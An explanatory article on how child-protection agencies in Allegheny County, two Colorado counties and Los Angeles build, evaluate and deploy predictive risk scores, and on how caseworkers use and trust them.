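# Predictive risk scores in human-services agencies: implementation, caseworker trust and feedback loops

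## Risk scores in human-services agencies and how they are made

A predictive risk model is a statistical model that uses past records to estimate the chance of a later event, such as a child entering foster care. Human-services agencies are the parts of government that protect children, help people find work and pay benefits. Their front-line officials (hotline screeners, social workers, job-centre advisers) are called caseworkers. Since the mid-2010s, some of these agencies have shown their staff the model's results as risk scores. A risk score is a single number, often from 1 to 20, that ranks one case against others.

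Caseworkers ration services and attention by deciding which family gets a visit, which job-seeker gets a training place and which benefit claim gets a second look, usually with little time and incomplete information. Rules settle some of these decisions and leave the rest to discretion, meaning the caseworker's own judgment within the rules. In the classic account of discretion, *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers have more cases than they can handle and meet situations too varied for any rulebook. He argued that they therefore rely on routines and shortcuts, and that their combined choices become the policy the public experiences. A legislature can promise to protect neglected children, for example, but whether anyone visits a particular home depends on a caseworker. Risk scores are used to inform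 decisions of this kind.

Child protection has the best evidence on what happens next. American agencies take about four million calls a year, concerning a tenth of the country's children, and staff often have minutes to choose which families to investigate (Grimon and Mills, 2026). *Better Together?*, the paper that gives these figures, reports a field experiment with a risk score in a large Colorado county.

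### From a phone call to a removal

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) since August 2016. If a teacher there reports that a pupil keeps arriving hungry and that the parents seem to be using drugs, the report is called a referral. It reaches the county's hotline directly or through ChildLine, the state's hotline. A screener records the allegation and the names of the child, siblings, parents and other adults at the address.

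State law then puts the referral in one of two classes. If it alleges abuse or severe neglect, the county must start an investigation within 24 hours, whatever the hotline staff think. These cases made up 17% of reports in 2015, according to *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), by the county's Department of Human Services (DHS). The teacher's report would belong to the other class, "general protective services", which covers neglect, truancy and substance use by parents, as Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) explains. The screener and a supervisor can screen such a referral out, which closes it, or screen it in, which means a formal investigation. They can also send someone for a short "field screen" first. Between April 2010 and May 2016, staff screened out 52%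 of these discretionary referrals.

In 2017 the hotline received 15,768 referrals, three quarters of them discretionary, and a typical referral took 30 to 60 minutes to process, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

If the staff screen the teacher's referral in, an investigator visits the home, talks to the child and the parents, and decides whether the family needs an open case with continuing services. In the most serious cases, the county asks a court for removal, which means taking the child from home and placing them in foster care. A judge decides, and the parents, the child and the county each have a lawyer. Removal is uncommon even after an investigation. Of the children whose referrals the county screened in between March 2010 and April 2014, 13% entered foster care within two years, compared with 5% of the children it screened out.

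In the Colorado county, by contrast, teams of about five caseworkers screen referrals together. They meet each weekday morning, hear each allegation read aloud, look up the family's history and talk until they all agree. During the trial they screened in about 30% of referrals, below the national average of about 50%. A family whose referral is screened out often never learns that anyone reported it.

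A needless investigation brings the state into a family's home and can stigmatise the parents, while a missed one can leave a child with someone dangerous.

### Checklists, actuarial forms and Allegheny's case for change

Agencies tried to make these decisions more uniform long before they had automated models. *Protecting Children, Preserving Families* (Scherz, 2011) describes the earlier paper tools. Some were consensus lists of warning signs that experts had agreed on. Others were actuarial forms, which listed factors that had predicted later abuse or neglect in past data. The California county where Scherz did fieldwork in 2005 and 2006 had an actuarial form with 23 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a parent had an arrest record. The social worker added up the points to get a risk level from low to very high.

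The forms did not produce the agreement their sponsors wanted. Scherz sat through a state training day at which social workers spent two hours on the case of a three-year-old with injuries to her face and neck. At her table, one colleague wanted foster care and another wanted to keep the family together. The instructor then announced that removal was the correct answer, without giving a threshold that would have led to it. One caseworker told Scherz that, with the tool his office was then using, he could mark every category high and close the case, or mark every category low and recommend removal, and his supervisor would sign either. Scherz concluded that the tools made decisions look consistent when nobody had settled how much risk justifies taking a child. Her objection also applies to automated scores, because an agency with a better estimate of a probability still has to decide what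 probability is high enough.

Before 2016, Allegheny County DHS screeners used no assessment tool at all, according to the department's April 2024 review of research. They were supposed to read the relevant parts of an unusually rich database, which linked child welfare files to jail, mental health and other records, before each decision. But nobody could check that they gave the same record the same weight from one family to the next. A father's recent arrest might count heavily against one family and go unnoticed in another family's case.

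The county's best-known argument for change, published on an earlier version of Allegheny County DHS's public web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, is that staff had been screening out 27% of the highest-risk cases and screening in 48% of the lowest-risk ones. These figures measure how often staff disagreed with the county's new model, because "highest risk" meant the cases that the model scored highest. They show staff error only to the extent that the model was right.

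The county had some reason to trust the model. Among the children it scored as highest risk, nine in ten of those whom staff had screened out were referred again within two years, and half of those whom staff had screened in entered foster care. Of the lowest-risk referrals that staff chose to investigate, 1% led to a removal. However, the often-repeated rates of 27% and 48% are less certain, because a table in the county's development report puts them at 25% and 24%. The first difference is small, and the second is presumably due to the two analyses using different cutoffs for "lowest risk".

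### Building the score

The second version of the AFST, which replaced the first in late 2018, is a good example because its developers published most of their method. The economist Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology led the team, and also led the work on the Colorado tool. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team started with every child named in a referral between April 2010 and July 2014. This gave them 82,211 rows of data, one for each child on each referral, covering 46,507 different children. They used old records because they needed to know what had happened to each child afterwards.

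The team then chose the target, the recorded event that the model learns to predict. They used removal within two years of a screened-in referral. This cut the data to 45,801 rows, because the records cannot show what an investigation would have led to for children the agency never investigated, a problem statisticians call selective labels.

The team attached 451 candidate predictors to each row. Many count earlier dealings with the agency, such as referrals, confirmed findings and spells in foster care, over the past 90, 180, 365 or 548 days. Others come from the county jail, juvenile probation and publicly funded mental health and addiction services. Birth records provide further predictors, such as the mother's age and whether Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, paid for the delivery. The county left out race because it added little accuracy, but acknowledged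 that other predictors, especially criminal history, correlate with race.

The model that combines all this is a logistic regression, a weighted sum converted into a probability. If p is the chance of removal and x₁ to xₖ are the predictors, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

and fitting the model means finding the weights b under which the removals in the data would have been most likely. With hundreds of predictors, many of them near-duplicates of one another, an ordinary fit picks up accidents of the particular sample and does badly on new cases. The team therefore used the lasso, a form of regression that penalises weights. Instead of minimising the misfit alone, it minimises

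misfit + λ(|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₖ|)

so that a predictor keeps a weight only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty costs. All other weights become exactly zero. The team picked the penalty λ by cross-validation, which means repeatedly fitting the model on nine tenths of the training data and testing it on the remaining tenth. In the end 126 predictors kept a weight.

For a new referral, software pulls the family's records, applies the stored weights to them and estimates each child's probability of removal. The system converts this probability, which caseworkers do not see, into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5% of the children in the reference data, so a child who scores 20 is among the 5% with the highest estimates. The household receives the highest score of any child on the referral.

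Scores of 18 to 20 are defined to cover 15% of children, but 24% of referrals fell under version 2's "high-risk protocol", which applied when the highest score on a referral was 18 or more and the referral included a child aged 16 or younger. The share of referrals can exceed the share of children because families with more children have more chances of a high score.

### How good is the ranking?

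The usual measure of a model like this is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who entered foster care than to a randomly chosen child who did not. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. A model with an AUC of 0.76 ranks such a pair correctly about three times in four.

The AUC measures how well the model ranks cases, not the share of decisions it gets right, although the county's question-and-answer document describes an AUC of 0.70 as an accuracy of "70 percent". It also does not depend on whether the probabilities are correct, since halving all of them would leave the ranking, and so the AUC, unchanged.

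Grimon and Mills report an AUC of 0.76 for the Colorado model and 0.72 for the AFST, which they take from an internal county report of 2019. They suggest that Colorado's larger training sample, about 500,000 rows from across the state, made up for its narrower range of records. The comparison is shaky because Vaithianathan and colleagues, also in 2019, published an AUC of 0.76 for version 2 of the AFST, which would make the two models equal. For version 1, the developers first reported 0.77 to 0.78, which the county later corrected to 0.70. The original test was too easy because some children in the test data had siblings in the training data.

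Random forests and boosted trees, which combine hundreds of decision trees, scored within half a point of the lasso's 0.76 on version 2's test data. Plain logistic regression scored 0.64. The team chose the lasso because a list of weights is much easier to install and debug than hundreds of trees.

A model should also outperform simpler methods, and Allegheny's did. On historical data, a rule flagging any family with two or more referrals in the past year flagged 21% of referrals, and 15% of the children on them entered foster care within two years. When version 1's score was used to pick the same number of referrals, 27% of the children did. The developers also compared their model with a California actuarial form of the kind Scherz describes. In Allegheny, the top-scoring 7% of children were 23 times as likely to enter foster care as the bottom group; with the form, the ratio was 9. This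 second comparison deserves less weight because the populations and follow-up periods differed, and because the form was designed to predict repeated maltreatment, while the Allegheny model was trained to predict removal.

### A score is not a percentage

In the Colorado county, a score of 1 corresponded to a chance of removal below 0.5%, a score of 15 to 14%, and a score of 20 to 48%. Someone who sees 15 out of 20 may well read it as a 75% chance. The chance rises by about 14 percentage points between scores of 1 and 15, then by 34 points between 15 and 20. Even at a score of 20, the model predicts that slightly more than half of the children will stay out of foster care.

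Because the bands are equal in size, removal is rare and risk is concentrated at one end, the middle bands differ little in risk while the last few differ widely. The Colorado tool showed the probability in a corner of the screen, and the caseworkers knew that the relationship between score and probability was uneven. But as far as Grimon and Mills could tell, the caseworkers discussed only the 1-to-20 score.

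The same pattern limits how well any cut-off can separate referrals that end in foster care from those that don't. In version 2's test data, a little under half of the referrals that met the high-risk definition ended with a child in foster care. Of all the referrals that ended that way, 54% had met the definition and 46% had scored below the cut-off.

### Predicting removal instead of harm

All of these results concern removal, which is an action by the state. A county that wants to protect children would rather predict abuse and neglect, but the developers of version 1 explained why they could not. The ideal data would track harm among children with whom no agency had intervened, and no such data exist. Deaths and near-deaths were far too rare to use, since only 21 children in almost five years died or nearly died more than 50 days after a referral. Confirmed findings of maltreatment were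 another option, but in Pennsylvania they mean little for discretionary referrals.

Version 1, in use from August 2016 to November 2018, predicted two proxy outcomes with separate models. One model predicted removal if staff screened the child in, and the other predicted a new referral if they screened the child out. The screener saw the highest score across both models and all children on the referral. For example, if an older child scored 12 for removal and 15 for re-referral, and a younger one scored 7 and 11, the screen showed 15.

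Version 2 dropped the re-referral model. Vaithianathan and colleagues explain that high re-referral scores could reflect a custody dispute, in which one parent keeps calling about the other, and that screeners found these cases less convincing candidates for investigation. Referrals are also the stage with the largest racial disparities, so a model that predicts them tends to overstate Black children's risk. When the team checked scores against hospital records of injuries, the re-referral model added nothing to the removal model.

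These are good reasons for the change, but it left removal as the target, which is closer to the agency's own conduct than re-referral. The county had defended re-referral as independent of the agency because neighbours and teachers make the calls. The county answers that removal is "reasonably independent" of its staff because a judge decides, with lawyers on every side. That is only partly convincing, because judges rule on the cases that caseworkers bring, and caseworkers bring cases only against families they have investigated.

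A better defence comes from outside records. Vaithianathan and colleagues call it a valid concern that such models may predict how the system responds rather than the underlying danger, so they checked the scores against records from Pittsburgh's children's hospital. For version 1, children with a score of 20 had hospital visits for physical assault at 17 times the rate of children with a score of 1, compared with 1.4 times the rate for accidental falls. For version 2, children on high-risk referrals had 1.46 times the odds of a later visit for an abusive injury, and the link was weaker for Black children (1.23) than for others (1.60). As a check, the team also tested cancer, which neglect does not cause, and found no clear link overall. Among non-Black children, however, high-risk referrals were associated with significantly more cancer, so the score probably partly reflects general ill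 health or heavier use of that hospital.

Data from Colorado support the same conclusion. Grimon and Mills used state hospital records that the model's developers had never seen to study families whose scores caseworkers could not see. Children with higher scores had more of the hospital visits that doctors associate with maltreatment, so removal is a usable proxy for harm. Descriptions of the Allegheny tool tend to omit that removal is only a proxy. As of October 2026, Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years".

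### The allegation may not count

Most of the predictive power of the Colorado tool's model comes from the household's past involvement with child protection, so the score mainly summarizes records that caseworkers could have looked up themselves. About 71% of the children in the trial had such a history in the family. The text of the call never reaches the servers that compute the score, so the score does not reflect what the caller has just alleged, although a caseworker would probably assume that it does.

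Version 1 of the AFST worked the same way. The developers wanted it to predict long-term risk and leave the current crisis to the screener, much as a hospital might warn a doctor treating a broken wrist that the patient is also likely to be readmitted. The score then supplies what a busy screener is most likely to miss, but it will sometimes conflict with the right decision. Caseworkers in Colorado practised on examples of such conflicts before the trial. A child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse must get an investigation whatever the score. A child with an extensive record may score near the top even when the current call concerns something that does not meet the legal definition of neglect.

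Version 2 of the AFST added the category of the current allegation (neglect, truancy, physical maltreatment and so on) to the predictors, though not the caller's account. Screeners had always relied heavily on the allegation, and the developers thought that leaving it out might have made version 1 less believable to screeners. A screener could treat the version 1 score and the allegation as separate pieces of information, but the version 2 score already takes the type of allegation into account. A screener who sees a high version 2 score and judges the risk to be even higher because the allegation sounds serious may be counting part of the same information twice.

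### An audit of the design choices

*The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, is the most detailed criticism of how the AFST was built. The auditors obtained the model's weights and nearly the same data that the developers had used, and worked mainly with an update of version 2 that was in use in July 2021. They argue that choices which look technical are policy decisions that nobody debated as policy. They open with a footnote in which the developers of version 1 call one of their cut-offs for selecting predictors "rather arbitrary".

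The auditors start with the household score. If three children in a family score 5, 10 and 18, the county's rules classify the family as high-risk, even if the call concerns only the child with the 5. When each child keeps an individual score, Black and non-Black families are spread fairly evenly over most of the scale. The household rule classifies 33% of Black households as high-risk, compared with 20% of non-Black households. The auditors found that family size does not explain the gap, because Black households scored higher than non-Black households of the same size.

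The auditors' other main complaint is about the records the model uses. Some predictors record whether a person has ever been in the county jail or on juvenile probation, even decades ago, which a family can never change. Juvenile probation records appeared in 27% of referrals involving Black households and 9% of other referrals. Removing either set of predictors barely reduced accuracy. The AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737 when the auditors refitted the model without the probation data, and it was also 0.737 without the "ever in" predictors.

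The county would have difficulty defending the "ever in" predictors on accuracy alone, because they contribute so little to the ranking. For the same reason, removing them does little to reduce the racial disparities. In referrals that named five or more people, the model recommended investigation for Black households 17.4 percentage points more often than for others. Without the "ever in" predictors the gap was 15.6 points, so most of it comes from other parts of the data.

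The auditors asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received none when they published. The county's general position appears in the April 2024 review. It compares the tool with the alternatives, unaided judgement or a manual form whose entries are subjective and prone to error, and argues that the AFST has narrowed racial gaps in screening. It adds that supervisors regularly override the recommended decision and that investigators never see the score. On the household rule, the county also points out, and the auditors acknowledge, that staff had to assess every child on a referral long before the tool existed. That requirement explains why the system scores every child, but not why the screener should see only the highest score.

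By the time of the audit, the county had moved to a third version, which again includes diagnoses of mental and behavioural disorders. The auditors believed the county had kept in this version several of the choices they criticised.

### Use in 2026

Most American child protection agencies still depend on manual tools rather than automated risk scores, according to *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*, an issue brief that the federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF) published in March 2026. The brief advocates predictive risk models, calling them more accurate, more consistent and far less laborious than manual tools. It grew out of a December 2025 meeting that ACF called to encourage agencies to adopt the models, which representatives of 21 state and local agencies attended. Only four of the states represented (California, Colorado, Oregon and Pennsylvania) had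 counties that used such models, according to StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, while Idaho was planning a statewide launch for March. ACF has since awarded $6 million to ten jurisdictions for pilots.

The brief also lists present and possible uses beyond the hotline, including supervising open investigations, monitoring children who remain at home, assigning staff according to risk, and matching children with foster carers.

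## Where the score enters the working day

Caseworkers can see a score before they discuss a family, after they have nearly decided what to do, or during an investigation. The score can come with a default action or be one more fact to consider. Four counties have published enough detail to compare: Allegheny; Douglas County, a wealthy suburb of Denver; a Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied but did not name; and Los Angeles, which now uses its score in two ways.

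| County | Who sees the result | When | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny | Screener and supervisor | After the screener has gathered the facts and rated the risk | The highest and lowest scores set a default, which a supervisor can override |
| Douglas | A team of three or more | After the team's preliminary decision | The team factors it into the final decision |
| Unnamed Colorado county | A team of about five | After someone reads out the call, before the discussion | Looking is optional, and the team must agree unanimously |
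| Los Angeles, high scores | The investigator's supervisor | Once an investigation is open | Supervise more closely |
| Los Angeles, low scores | The supervisor and a senior manager | In the first five days after the hotline orders an investigation | Consider closing the referral without a visit |

### Allegheny: a score with a default

Before August 2016, Allegheny's screeners collected information and their supervisors made the screening decisions. Some screeners searched the county's linked records for nearly every report and others for fewer than half, according to *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), a county-commissioned evaluation by Hornby Zeller Associates. A search usually took 10 to 15 minutes but could take hours for a family with a long history.

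The screener's job changed when the AFST was introduced. The screener still takes the call and gathers the facts, but now also rates the child's risk and safety, clicks to generate the score, and recommends screening the referral in or out. The supervisor approves or changes the recommendation. In the early software, the boxes for the risk and safety rating locked once the screener had viewed the score. One screener wanted them unlocked so that staff could revise their answers, but the lock meant that screeners entered their own rating before seeing the score.

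Staff must run the score before they can finalise a decision. In April 2017 about one referral in ten received no score, because the county had no more than basic details, such as age and address, on anyone involved. Staff decided those referrals as they had before the score was introduced.

Allegheny County added a default for the highest scores. Under version 1, a removal score of 18 or more made the referral a "mandatory screen-in". The county chose that threshold to catch as many as possible of the children at heightened risk of a fatal or near-fatal injury. Despite the name, a supervisor could override the default by writing down a reason, which the county then reviewed. Version 2 renamed this the high-risk protocol and added an equivalent for low scores. If the household's score is 10 or less and every child is at least 12, the default is to screen out the referral, and a supervisor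 who wants an investigation must override it. For referrals that meet neither condition, staff see the score and decide at their own discretion.

The county calls the defaults "nudges" and chose them because it feared that a stronger rule would give the score too much power. In 2019 the county reported that the defaults had brought decisions only slightly closer to the model and that staff followed the high-risk default about 61% of the time.

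Judges do not see the score and, as of April 2024, neither did investigators. In 2019 the county considered sharing it with investigation managers and supervisors because it believed that too many high-risk families were still getting no services, or the wrong priority, after an investigation.

A default also depends on staff running the model in time. In late 2017, as calls increased and colleagues left or went on medical leave, the hotline staff stopped following the full procedure. They sorted incoming referrals into serious, possibly serious and probably not serious, based on the allegation alone. A week or two later, some referrals in the last group turned out to have high AFST scores. Front-line managers had not reported the problem, and the county had no monitoring that would have caught it. The county admitted it was lucky to notice at all. It then gave the hotline extra support and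 began tracking how long each referral waited for a score and a decision.

### What Allegheny's screeners told the evaluators

Hornby Zeller Associates, a consulting firm, interviewed 23 administrators, supervisors and screeners in July 2016, just before the launch. That December it interviewed a dozen more people, including a family court judge and staff of outside organisations. Sixteen of the 21 screeners answered its first survey in September 2016, two months after the launch, and 18 answered a follow-up in early 2017, after the county had fixed some early faults.

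| Screeners who said that they ... | September 2016 (of 16) | Early 2017 (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| used the score for all or most recommendations | 7 | 7 |
| used it sometimes | 4 | 6 |
| used it rarely or never | 5 | 5 |
| expected it to strengthen screening | 7 | 8 |
| expected it to make no difference | 8 | 8 |
| expected it to make screening worse | 1 | 2 |
| found it easy or very easy to use | 11 | 11 |

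With so few people, one person's changed answer moves a percentage by about six points, so opinion seems to have barely moved in the first half-year. The county later reported that 72% of screeners were using the tool "at least occasionally", which is correct but includes the six who used it only sometimes. *Using Integrated Data to Support Practice*, a slide deck from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, adds that staff viewed the score in 100% of cases. Staff had to generate a score to finish a referral, so that figure shows that they followed the procedure, but not whether the score influenced their decisions.

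Some screeners explained why the score had no effect on their recommendations. Three said they had already decided what to recommend before they ran it. Another objected that families with open cases always score high, so a high score adds no new information about them. When a score was high, 11 of the 18 screeners rarely or never went back to search the linked records more thoroughly, mostly for the sensible reason that they had already searched them.

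In the follow-up survey, 17 of the 18 said they understood what the score predicted, but only nine were confident that its predictions were accurate. Thirteen occasionally saw a score that seemed wrong given what they knew of the family, and two saw one more often. Several complained that the model could not account for a family already getting help and improving. The outside interviewees viewed the tool more favorably. The judge admitted that she could not assess the algorithm herself, but she supported the tool because she trusted the people who had presented it.

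The screen shows the score on a picture of a thermometer, which seven of the 16 screeners in the first survey found helpful, three found of little or no help, and six had no opinion about. (The evaluation's executive summary gets this backwards and reports that most of those with an opinion found it of little use.)

Many of the complaints were about software. The tool was slow and sometimes timed out before it produced a score. Duplicate identity numbers could distort a score, and missing ones could prevent it from appearing. The county corrected the identity-number faults in November 2016 but still listed the slowness as unresolved in its 2019 account. It also gave staff a way to report scores that looked wrong, which it called the "WTF button" in its slides.

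Version 2, which went live two years after these fixes, dropped the re-referral score and added the type of allegation, which screeners had requested. The county says it agreed to the request because the change increased screeners' confidence in the score, something Hornby Zeller Associates had recommended working on. Hornby Zeller had also suggested a usage target, such as having 85% of screeners use the tool always or almost always. Such a target would measure how often staff consult the score, which can rise without any improvement in their decisions.

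### Two Colorado counties: the score in a meeting

Colorado requires its counties to discuss most referrals in RED Teams, short for "read, evaluate, direct". Douglas County therefore had to fit its score, the Douglas County Decision Aide, into a group discussion. Two or three teams, each with at least one supervisor and two caseworkers, meet every morning to review the previous day's referrals.

Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues (2019), in *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*, describe how the county decided when to reveal the score. About three months before the launch, staff held mock meetings on recent referrals. They made a decision, saw the score, discussed whether to change their minds, and then learned what had happened to the family in the following months. The staff agreed that the score made them look beyond the allegation to the family's history, but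 when to show it remained undecided. Showing the score first might save time and keep a team from forming a view and then looking only for evidence to support it. Showing it last might make the team think harder, and some feared that a team shown a high score first would screen the family in without further thought.

The county then tried both arrangements in a four-week trial. For roughly the first two weeks, teams saw the score before they discussed the referral, and for the rest they saw it only after a preliminary decision. The county chose the second arrangement. The developers report focus groups and other feedback but no comparison of the decisions made or of what happened to the children, so this was a trial of what staff preferred. All teams also used the two arrangements in the same order, so they may have been more comfortable with the second partly because they had become used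 to the tool.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 of these meetings, recorded soon after the tool was introduced in 2019. On average, a team spent three minutes on the family's past records, four and a half on the new report and three on deliberation. Teams with access to the score opened it only after this, with instructions to factor it into the final decision. Most had made up their minds by then, and the score rarely changed them. The county has since updated the model, and the teams moved to online meetings during the pandemic, so current practice may differ.

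Officially the Douglas score is only advice, but the county planned for an intake manager and an administrator to review decisions as they came in when a team wanted to screen out a high-scoring referral. It planned only periodic reviews of low-scoring referrals that a team had screened in. A team can therefore expect its managers to question it that day if it ignores a high score, but probably not if it ignores a low one. This gives staff a mild reason to investigate when in doubt.

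The county also debated whether investigators should see the score. Without it, an investigator sent to a home over a trivial allegation because the score was high may not understand the reason for the visit and may miss the chance to offer help. But knowing the score may lead an investigator to find the risk they expect. The county withheld the score from investigators and tried not to assign a case to anyone who had been on the team that screened it in.

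In the unnamed Colorado county where Grimon and Mills ran their trial from November 2020 to March 2022, the score came earlier in the meeting. After the team heard the allegation, someone, usually the supervisor, looked up the score and read it aloud before the discussion. The screen showed a score for each child, with the highest most prominent, but did not explain why it was high or low. Managers encouraged teams to look at the score but did not require it, and there was no penalty for not looking. Meeting notes record a score in 73% of the cases with an available score, so teams used it at least that often.

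Reading out the score in a meeting has its own difficulties. Farley, Loper and colleagues (2023) observed and interviewed staff in two unnamed county agencies for *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies*. Supervisors opened the score in these agencies too, and they valued it more than other staff did, as extra information and as a form of accountability. Practitioners described technical problems, poor fit between the score and the content of the referral, and difficulty using the tool in group decisions.

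### Los Angeles: watching open investigations

A 2019 state audit found that supervisors at the Los Angeles County Department of Children and Family Services (DCFS) often reviewed safety and risk assessments long after social workers had acted on them, according to Route Fifty's *Child abuse risk analysis tool flags families that need enhanced social services*. The county therefore wanted to tell supervisors early which investigations needed their attention. It planned for 18 months and started the pilot in three regional offices in August 2021, according to *The Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Pilot* (Los Angeles County DCFS, 2022).

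Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* that they deliberately placed the model between decision points so that it would support staff decisions without dictating them. Hotline staff decide whether to investigate without the score. The model then scores each new investigation, and a flag marks the riskiest tenth for "Enhanced Support" on a list that supervisors already used. For every open investigation, supervisors also get a summary of the family's history, updated nightly. The flag was originally going to read "complex risk", but an advisory group on racial disparities wanted a label that reflected less badly on families.

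The county let each office decide how to respond to a flag. *Risk Stratification Pilot Implementation Monitoring* (Kalisher and Abendroth, 2022) covers the first three months, when the model flagged 151 investigations, 7.7% of the total. One office set a protocol with early and frequent consultations, another reported more oversight from its administrators, and some staff saw no change in practice. Supervisors typically had one or two flagged investigations at a time, though one had seven. Early complaints were about small type, slow reports and summaries that identified family members by number. Within three weeks, the county had enlarged the type and added names.

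Giving flagged families more attention also took time. Social workers doubted that 30 days was enough for a family with so much history, and some said that their other families "took a back seat". Kalisher and Abendroth recommended a formal protocol and more time for the investigators. An agency with a fixed number of staff can watch some families more closely only by watching others less, which is easy to overlook when the agency presents a score as a way of directing attention.

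Los Angeles County DCFS announced favourable results from the pilot offices in September 2024 (*New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety*, 2024), and the expansion began the following June. A July addendum to *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2026) lists 19 offices, the last due to start in late summer 2026. The model now sorts investigations into ten bands, and an investigation gets the Enhanced Support flag if it scores 10 and involves a child aged 10 or younger. The county investigated about 30,000 referrals in 2025, so this is by far the largest of the four systems.

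The addendum describes a second use, which departs from the original principle. Since July 2025, the model has marked some low-scoring investigations for "Enhanced Referral Review", in which staff consider whether to close the referral before anyone visits the family. The score is now tied to a staff decision, which can reverse the hotline's decision to investigate.

The county allows this use only when the investigation scores in the bottom half and has a five-day response time, which means hotline staff saw no immediate danger. Nobody involved can have an open case, and the referral cannot allege physical abuse, sexual abuse, severe neglect or a caretaker's incapacity. Earlier confirmed findings against an adult or concerning a child also disqualify an investigation. In the three pilot offices, 58% of the investigations opened between mid-July and mid-December 2025 scored in the bottom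 half, but only 19% (378 of 2,005) met all the conditions then in force. The county expanded the criteria in April 2026.

The three offices organise the reviews differently. Palmdale and Santa Clarita hold a one-hour meeting every Tuesday, with a facilitator, a worksheet and a note-taker, to consider referrals that arrived between Friday and Monday. Torrance, which has more referrals, holds 10-to-30-minute conversations among the social worker, the supervisor and a senior manager whenever a suitable referral arrives. In each office, those present can decide by consensus to close the referral, close it and link the family to services, or continue the investigation.

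The email alert goes out the day after the referral arrives, when a social worker may already have contacted the family. In Torrance, where staff work four ten-hour days a week, a review can slip to the fourth or fifth day, and the flag disappears after the fifth. Social workers who spend hours preparing a review that ends in closure may get no credit for the work and go straight back into the rotation for new cases. Torrance now gives them credit, but because this might tempt them to close referrals too readily, supervisors there first check which referrals deserve a review.

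All three offices also report that the caller's account sometimes shows that a flagged neglect referral plainly needs a visit. Usually the family has little history, so the score is low. County staff had seen signs of this problem earlier, when they examined 40 low-scoring referrals involving Black children and judged that the hotline had been right to send investigators, often because of domestic violence, which is not among the allegations that rule out a review. As a safeguard, people read the caller's account before they close any referral.

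The planned evaluation runs for three months from May 2026 and adds a fourth office, Santa Fe Springs. Managers will report each week what they decided about every flagged referral and why, and the team will link these answers to later referrals and investigation findings. The results should show how many families avoid an investigation because staff close their referrals, and how many of those families are reported to the hotline again. They will be weaker evidence that the closures were safe, because staff choose which referrals to close, presumably the least worrying, and the plan describes no comparison group of similar referrals that staff investigated.

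### Buying the model and keeping it running

Allegheny asked for bids in 2014 and received 15 proposals. Version 1 cost $1,185,424, of which $500,000 went to the university team that designed the model and $280,000 to the consulting firm Deloitte for the technology. The remaining third paid for two outside evaluations. The county insisted on owning the model, so it can publish it, rebuild it or hire someone else to maintain it. In Los Angeles, university researchers led the modelling, while county information systems staff maintain the database it draws on.

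The choice of database also determines when a score can appear. Allegheny's software pulls the family's records while the screener waits. Douglas County depends on a state system that matches people to their histories overnight, so no score exists for a referral that needs an urgent response. Eiermann and colleagues also found that the tool ran once a day at the close of business and did not go back to score late arrivals, so some referrals received after 5 pm had no score when the team met and teams guessed what it might have been.

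Matching people to their histories is also difficult. Douglas County's system linked two records only if the first name, last name, social security number and date of birth all agreed, so if a caller did not know a father's birthday, the model could miss his history. The developers compared this rule with a more flexible matching program on 8,117 people and found that the county's rule did very well. The county adopted the few additions they suggested. Allegheny uses flexible matching and still misses some duplicates.

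Training in Douglas County lasted three hours and included simulated meetings. It covered what the model predicts, how to open the score and, above all, the policy that scores leave out the current allegation, do not dictate a response and are for the screening team only. Even so, Eiermann and colleagues found that staff had little idea how the scores worked, and some admitted that they had not read the materials. In Allegheny, 11 of the 16 screeners in the first survey said that the training had prepared them somewhat or very well. One member of the county's quality and analytics teams said that people forget the score is not about the current allegation. Another pointed out that screeners ordinarily use "risk" to mean imminent danger, while the model estimates something that may happen within two years. Three hours is probably enough to teach staff how to open the score, but an agency that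 wants them to keep such distinctions in mind will have to repeat them.

A model also needs maintenance because the databases it uses change. Allegheny's first version calculated about a thousand variables, many of them near-copies written as separate scripts, so one error could need correcting in many places. The code for some variables searched the tables of completed records, but during a call the information was still in temporary tables. When the coding of mental health diagnoses changed, some conditions suddenly seemed more or less common than in the data used to build the model. At first the county relied on analysts to notice such shifts, and some scores were wrong.

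Douglas County had automatic checks from early on. Its software keeps a 100-day moving average of each of the 460 predictors and raises an alert if an average stays more than three standard deviations from its original level for 30 days. The developers chose these settings to avoid false alarms that would lead people to ignore the alerts. They also describe an error the checks would miss. If half the people in the data are male and someone accidentally swaps the codes for male and female, the average does not change, but the scores become much less accurate.

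### Which designs anyone has compared

Both Colorado counties ran randomised trials that compared having a score with not having one. The trials cannot show whether the score works better before or after deliberation, because each county used only one of these orders throughout its trial. The only direct comparison of the two orders is Douglas County's four weeks of staff feedback.

Nobody has randomly assigned referrals to either a default or plain advice. Allegheny had its high-risk default from the first day, so there is no earlier period with a score but no default. It introduced the low-risk default at the same time as a new model, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Grimon and Mills used a statistical model to estimate what a mandatory threshold might have done in their county, but they did not impose one.

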